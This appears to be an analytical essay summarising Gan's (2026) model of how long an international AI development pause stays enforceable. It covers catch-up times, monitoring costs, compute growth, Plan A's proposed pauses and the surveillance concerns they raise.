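A covert project on hidden chips would be slow. A government could move much faster by secretly using its declared data centres, if it could deceive the inspectors for long enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time its rival would have to respond.

The model covers takeoff and borrows the AI Futures Project's example, in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Compute, K, grows exponentially with time, t, in months:

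K = K₀ × e^(gt)

K₀ is compute at the start and g is its growth rate, which Gan sets so that compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, goes from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research when models have reached capability F. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed.

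Safety knowledge, S, grows separately:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

The amount learned in a month is σ when safety research gets 5% of compute, and y(s) adjusts this for any other share, s. Quadrupling the share makes learning 1.5 times as fast. The final equation gives the hazard, λ, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of running a model of capability F, and it lasts as long as the model is in use. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. A pause stops the danger from training but not the danger from running existing models.

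### How a rival catches up

The second country in the model, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. Its capability, F_B, rises in two ways:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first part is the follower's own research. Its initial speed is a, and γ is the growth rate of the follower's research capacity, which is half the growth rate of compute because ε is 0.5. The fraction φ(F_B)/φ(0) makes research faster as the follower's models improve. The second part is copying, through published papers, leaks or theft. Copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month and stops once the follower catches up.

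If the leader halts, copying closes most of the gap quickly and then fades, because less is left to copy. The follower has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own research. With a constant research speed, the calculation is simple:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap in capability when the leader halts. Gan takes the starting catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to two figures that nobody has measured. If a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, it must close about 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, and copying must supply 81% of its initial progress.

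In the next step of the calculation, both countries pause while compute keeps growing. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. If it starts after six months, it needs 10.25 months. That falls to 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 if it starts after two. An inspection system that reliably detected cheating within ten months would therefore be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

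### When cheating becomes worth the risk

Whether a government would use this opportunity depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country the same four payoffs. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, a pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5, and an open race is worth 1.0. Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6, so a government that discovers cheating in time would restart its own research rather than keep waiting, and both countries would end up in an open race.

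Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). With T for the payoff from a successful secret advance, C for a mutual pause and R for a race, complying is at least as attractive as cheating if

mw ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

For these payoffs, the right-hand side is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. But monitoring costs each country ηm, where η is the cost per unit, which Gan sets at 27. No country will accept a monitoring cost greater than its gain from avoiding a race, so m can be at most (C − R)/η = 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month (one every 18 months).

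Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Even before then, cooperation is possible but not assured, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will both race.

Gan's other cases show what moves the date.

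| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to keep. In the simulation, it reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

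Halving the cost of monitoring sustains the agreement until nearly the end of the planned 36 months. From month 31.8, a rival that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies.

### What rests on the payoffs

The shrinking catch-up time depends on fewer assumptions than the date of month 18.9. In the model, catch-up time falls whenever compute grows and the follower does some research of its own, whatever governments want. The result barely changes if takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, with a catch-up time of 5.80 months after two years. The date also depends on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control.

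Small changes to those values greatly change when cooperation ends. In the main example, strategic control is worth four times as much as everything else a country gains from surviving. At five times, the critical window would be 8.1 months and cooperation would end around month 14. At three times, the window would be 4.6 months and cooperation would last until about month 30.

The payoffs also assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, although the risk in the simulation is 80%. Using the simulated risks, Gan finds that an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that a government would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to do so isn't believable. Safety research later makes the threat believable, but by then the agreement can last only about four more months. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead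 of 75%, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1 at the same monitoring cost, because avoiding a race is worth less.

The standard for deterrence is weak too. The minimum level of monitoring would catch only 32% of secret advances in time. That is enough to deter a government that makes exactly the calculation in the model, but a reckless one would succeed in about two of every three attempts. Catching 90% of attempts would require monitoring six times as intensive on the first day, well beyond what either country would accept in the example.

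On the other hand, the model may exaggerate what cheating achieves, because it counts overtaking the frozen leader as a strategic victory. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still finishes takeoff first, at month 39.6, since the follower has nobody left to copy once it is ahead. Overtaking matters only if a country could use a temporary lead, for example to disable its rival's computers.

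### Compute growth and the Chinese gap in 2026

Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) reports that the compute sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. A rough calculation with Gan's equations then puts the end of cooperation at about month 27 instead of month 18.9.

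Another Epoch AI estimate, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), gives a slightly faster growth rate than Gan assumes. It measures how much work all existing chips could do running AI agents, which newer chips are especially good at. If AI agents do most of the research during takeoff, this figure may be more relevant, though Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The United Nations also reports a doubling every six months, but that is for the compute used to train frontier models over the past decade, not the compute that countries own.

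The six-month lag is harder to assess. In May 2025, the security firm Recorded Future put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. In July 2026, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan thought the American lead was perhaps eight months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with published weights, about three months behind the best public models. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability for open-weight models.

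Six months is therefore a reasonable middle value, but a shorter lag could rule out cooperation. If catch-up time stayed at twice the lag, as in Gan's example, a three-month lag would give a window of six months on the first day. That is already less than 6.89 months, so cooperation would never begin at the assumed cost of monitoring. An eight-month lag would give 16 months. The comparisons also leave out stronger models that American companies have not released, which would make the true gap wider. Some of the open-weight models' progress may come from copying American ones, and a pause would interrupt that progress.

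### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's second pause is supposed to last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. None of Gan's cases with an 18-month takeoff gets much past month 30. Continuing the follower's equation to month 60 gives a catch-up time of only about 1.1 months.

However, compute grows more slowly than that during Plan A's second pause. Forethought quotes the plan's growth for 2034 to 2040 as 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.3-fold to twofold. In the middle of that range, compute doubles about every 18 months. If the other inputs stay the same, cooperation then lasts until roughly month 50. That is about 10 months short of five years, and cheaper monitoring could make up the difference.

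Plan A also makes the agreement harder to sustain because it intends companies in several countries to have caught up with the frontier by 2035, which would leave neither side much of a lead to lose. Gan finds that an agreement between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a secret advance must gain 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, and never begins if six months is enough. Once AI reaches top-expert level, a cheat might need far less than six months, because the group forecasts that superintelligence would follow in two. If two months were enough, an agreement would require monitoring at less than 30% of the cost in the main example.

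Keeping a clear leader would lengthen the window but make the agreement harder to sign. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes commentators who doubt that China would accept a deal that fixed it in second place, or that the United States would accept one that did not. Similarly, in the model, if the leader would get 55% rather than 50% of the control in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

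Plan A deals with a short window through faster detection. Gan's minimum on the first day is one finding every 31 months, on average, whereas monitoring devices in every data centre might detect forbidden training within days. If they work that well, cheating in declared data centres becomes unattractive even when the window is short. The remaining danger is a covert project on hidden chips. In the model, the follower gets so much from copying that its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. A covert project with similar compute and the same access to the leader's methods might therefore reach a frozen frontier in about a year, though going far beyond it would take much longer.

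### Rules in one country that raise the global risk

The same model shows why the order of national and international limits matters. Gan tests rules that bind only the leader while the follower continues at full speed. The table compares the global risk of catastrophe under four of these rules with the risk when there is no limit.

| Rule in the leading country | If the first country to finish ends the danger from the other | If both countries finish takeoff |
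|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |

For the leader alone, the risk ceiling reduces the risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models reduces it to 68%. With a rival racing, both rules raise the global risk (first column). They slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous. This lets the follower, which does less effective safety research, nearly catch up at a high level of capability. Under the ceiling, the follower's share of the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. Fixed compute shares spread the delay across takeoff, so the follower has less chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

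This is a good reason to be careful about adopting risk ceilings without an agreement. A government acting alone could use fixed compute shares first and wait to adopt a risk ceiling until its rival has accepted one too.

The ranking depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If both countries finish, most of the benefit of acting alone disappears. Even a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% under Gan's assumption, because the follower's safety research is still only half as effective when the pause ends. If the follower learns as much about safety as the leader normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader falls from 94% to 62%. Sharing safety research with a rival may therefore do more good than any limit on the leader.

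### Slowing the clock

The most direct remedy is to limit chip production. If compute stops growing, the follower's research capacity stops growing too, and the response window stays the same length. Forethought suggests starting with a ban on new compute and chip factories, and letting capability rise slowly through better software.

The main argument for this order is that governments can reverse it. They can bring more chips into use later, but will find it very hard to destroy data centres and factories that have become valuable. The disadvantages are that safety researchers would have less compute, and that better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to covert projects. More efficient models may also reason in ways that people cannot read, which would make them harder to monitor than larger models that reason in ordinary language.

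Under Plan A, the countries instead build the data centres and rely on the threat to destroy them. China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily attack them, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other country. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports three conditions that Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, sets for building more data centres: covert projects must be a serious concern, verification must be reliable, and there must be a reliable way to destroy the compute if the deal fails.

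The last condition is the most doubtful. Forethought calculates that the extra compute would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. One that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under the square-root relationship in Gan's model, the same growth in compute would shorten it to about five weeks by 2033 and four days by 2040. On either estimate, a government that spent several days checking an alarm could be too late by 2040.

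A country that detects a violation might also decide not to attack. Nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to attack, whereas this plan needs a country to attack its rival's data centres even though it will lose its own, and possibly its chip factories and robots as well. A new president may fear a race less than the certain destruction of much of the economy. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

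Less drastic measures also prolong cooperation. In Gan's example, being able to restart research immediately rather than after two months extends cooperation by eight months. Governments could therefore agree on their responses in advance and keep research teams ready. Better security slows copying, and halving the rate of copying raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. An agreement could also require detection to get faster each year, or schedule an earlier restart if inspectors cannot achieve this. These measures cost little compared with dismantling an industry, and governments could test most of them before a pause begins.

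### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Monitoring good enough to deter a government can also give governments new power over everyone else. In Plan A, inspectors could read the data that passes through AI chips by tapping the optical cables. The critic of the AI Futures Project points out that if most business, politics and private life comes to depend on AI, this would let a government watch nearly all of it. The plan includes some privacy protection for customers, but under its eventual caps, the equivalent of about 100 million H100s would have full or partial guarantees that nobody keeps the data, and up to 100 billion would have none.

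One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share. He or she also argued that the alternatives are worse, since a race could leave a few companies or one government in control of the most powerful AI. The comparison with a race is fair, but it does not address the objection that a government could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy protection, because the agreement punishes countries that build forbidden AI, not those that spy on their own citizens.

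Rules for the chips themselves are less intrusive. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not cover ordinary laptops and phones. Training one frontier model on laptops and phones would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. If production of consumer devices doubled, governments might have to tax them or require designs that cannot train AI. The essay accepts that a ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, and that governments might adopt it without the rules meant to spread power.

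The futurist Ramez Naam, quoted by thezvi, considers the plan authoritarian in effect despite its good intentions, and says it violates at least the spirit of American protections for free speech and privacy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says a pause button that shuts down everyone's compute, including its owner's, is hard to use for domination, while one that lets its owner cut off enemies and continue alone is much more dangerous. Plan A's mutual destruction is closer to the first kind, though a country that depended less on AI than its rival could still gain by triggering it.

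How much inspectors need to see depends on the stage. In a first pause, when models cannot do much research alone, inspectors can check that chips are running approved models without reading what customers write. Once models can automate AI research, inspectors also need to know what people use them for. This strengthens the case for reading private conversations, which will also be more revealing by then. Parties could limit how much inspectors need to read by keeping models that are good at AI research in a few closely watched data centres and releasing models that are bad at it to the public. They would also have fewer data centres to watch if they had limited chip production from the start.
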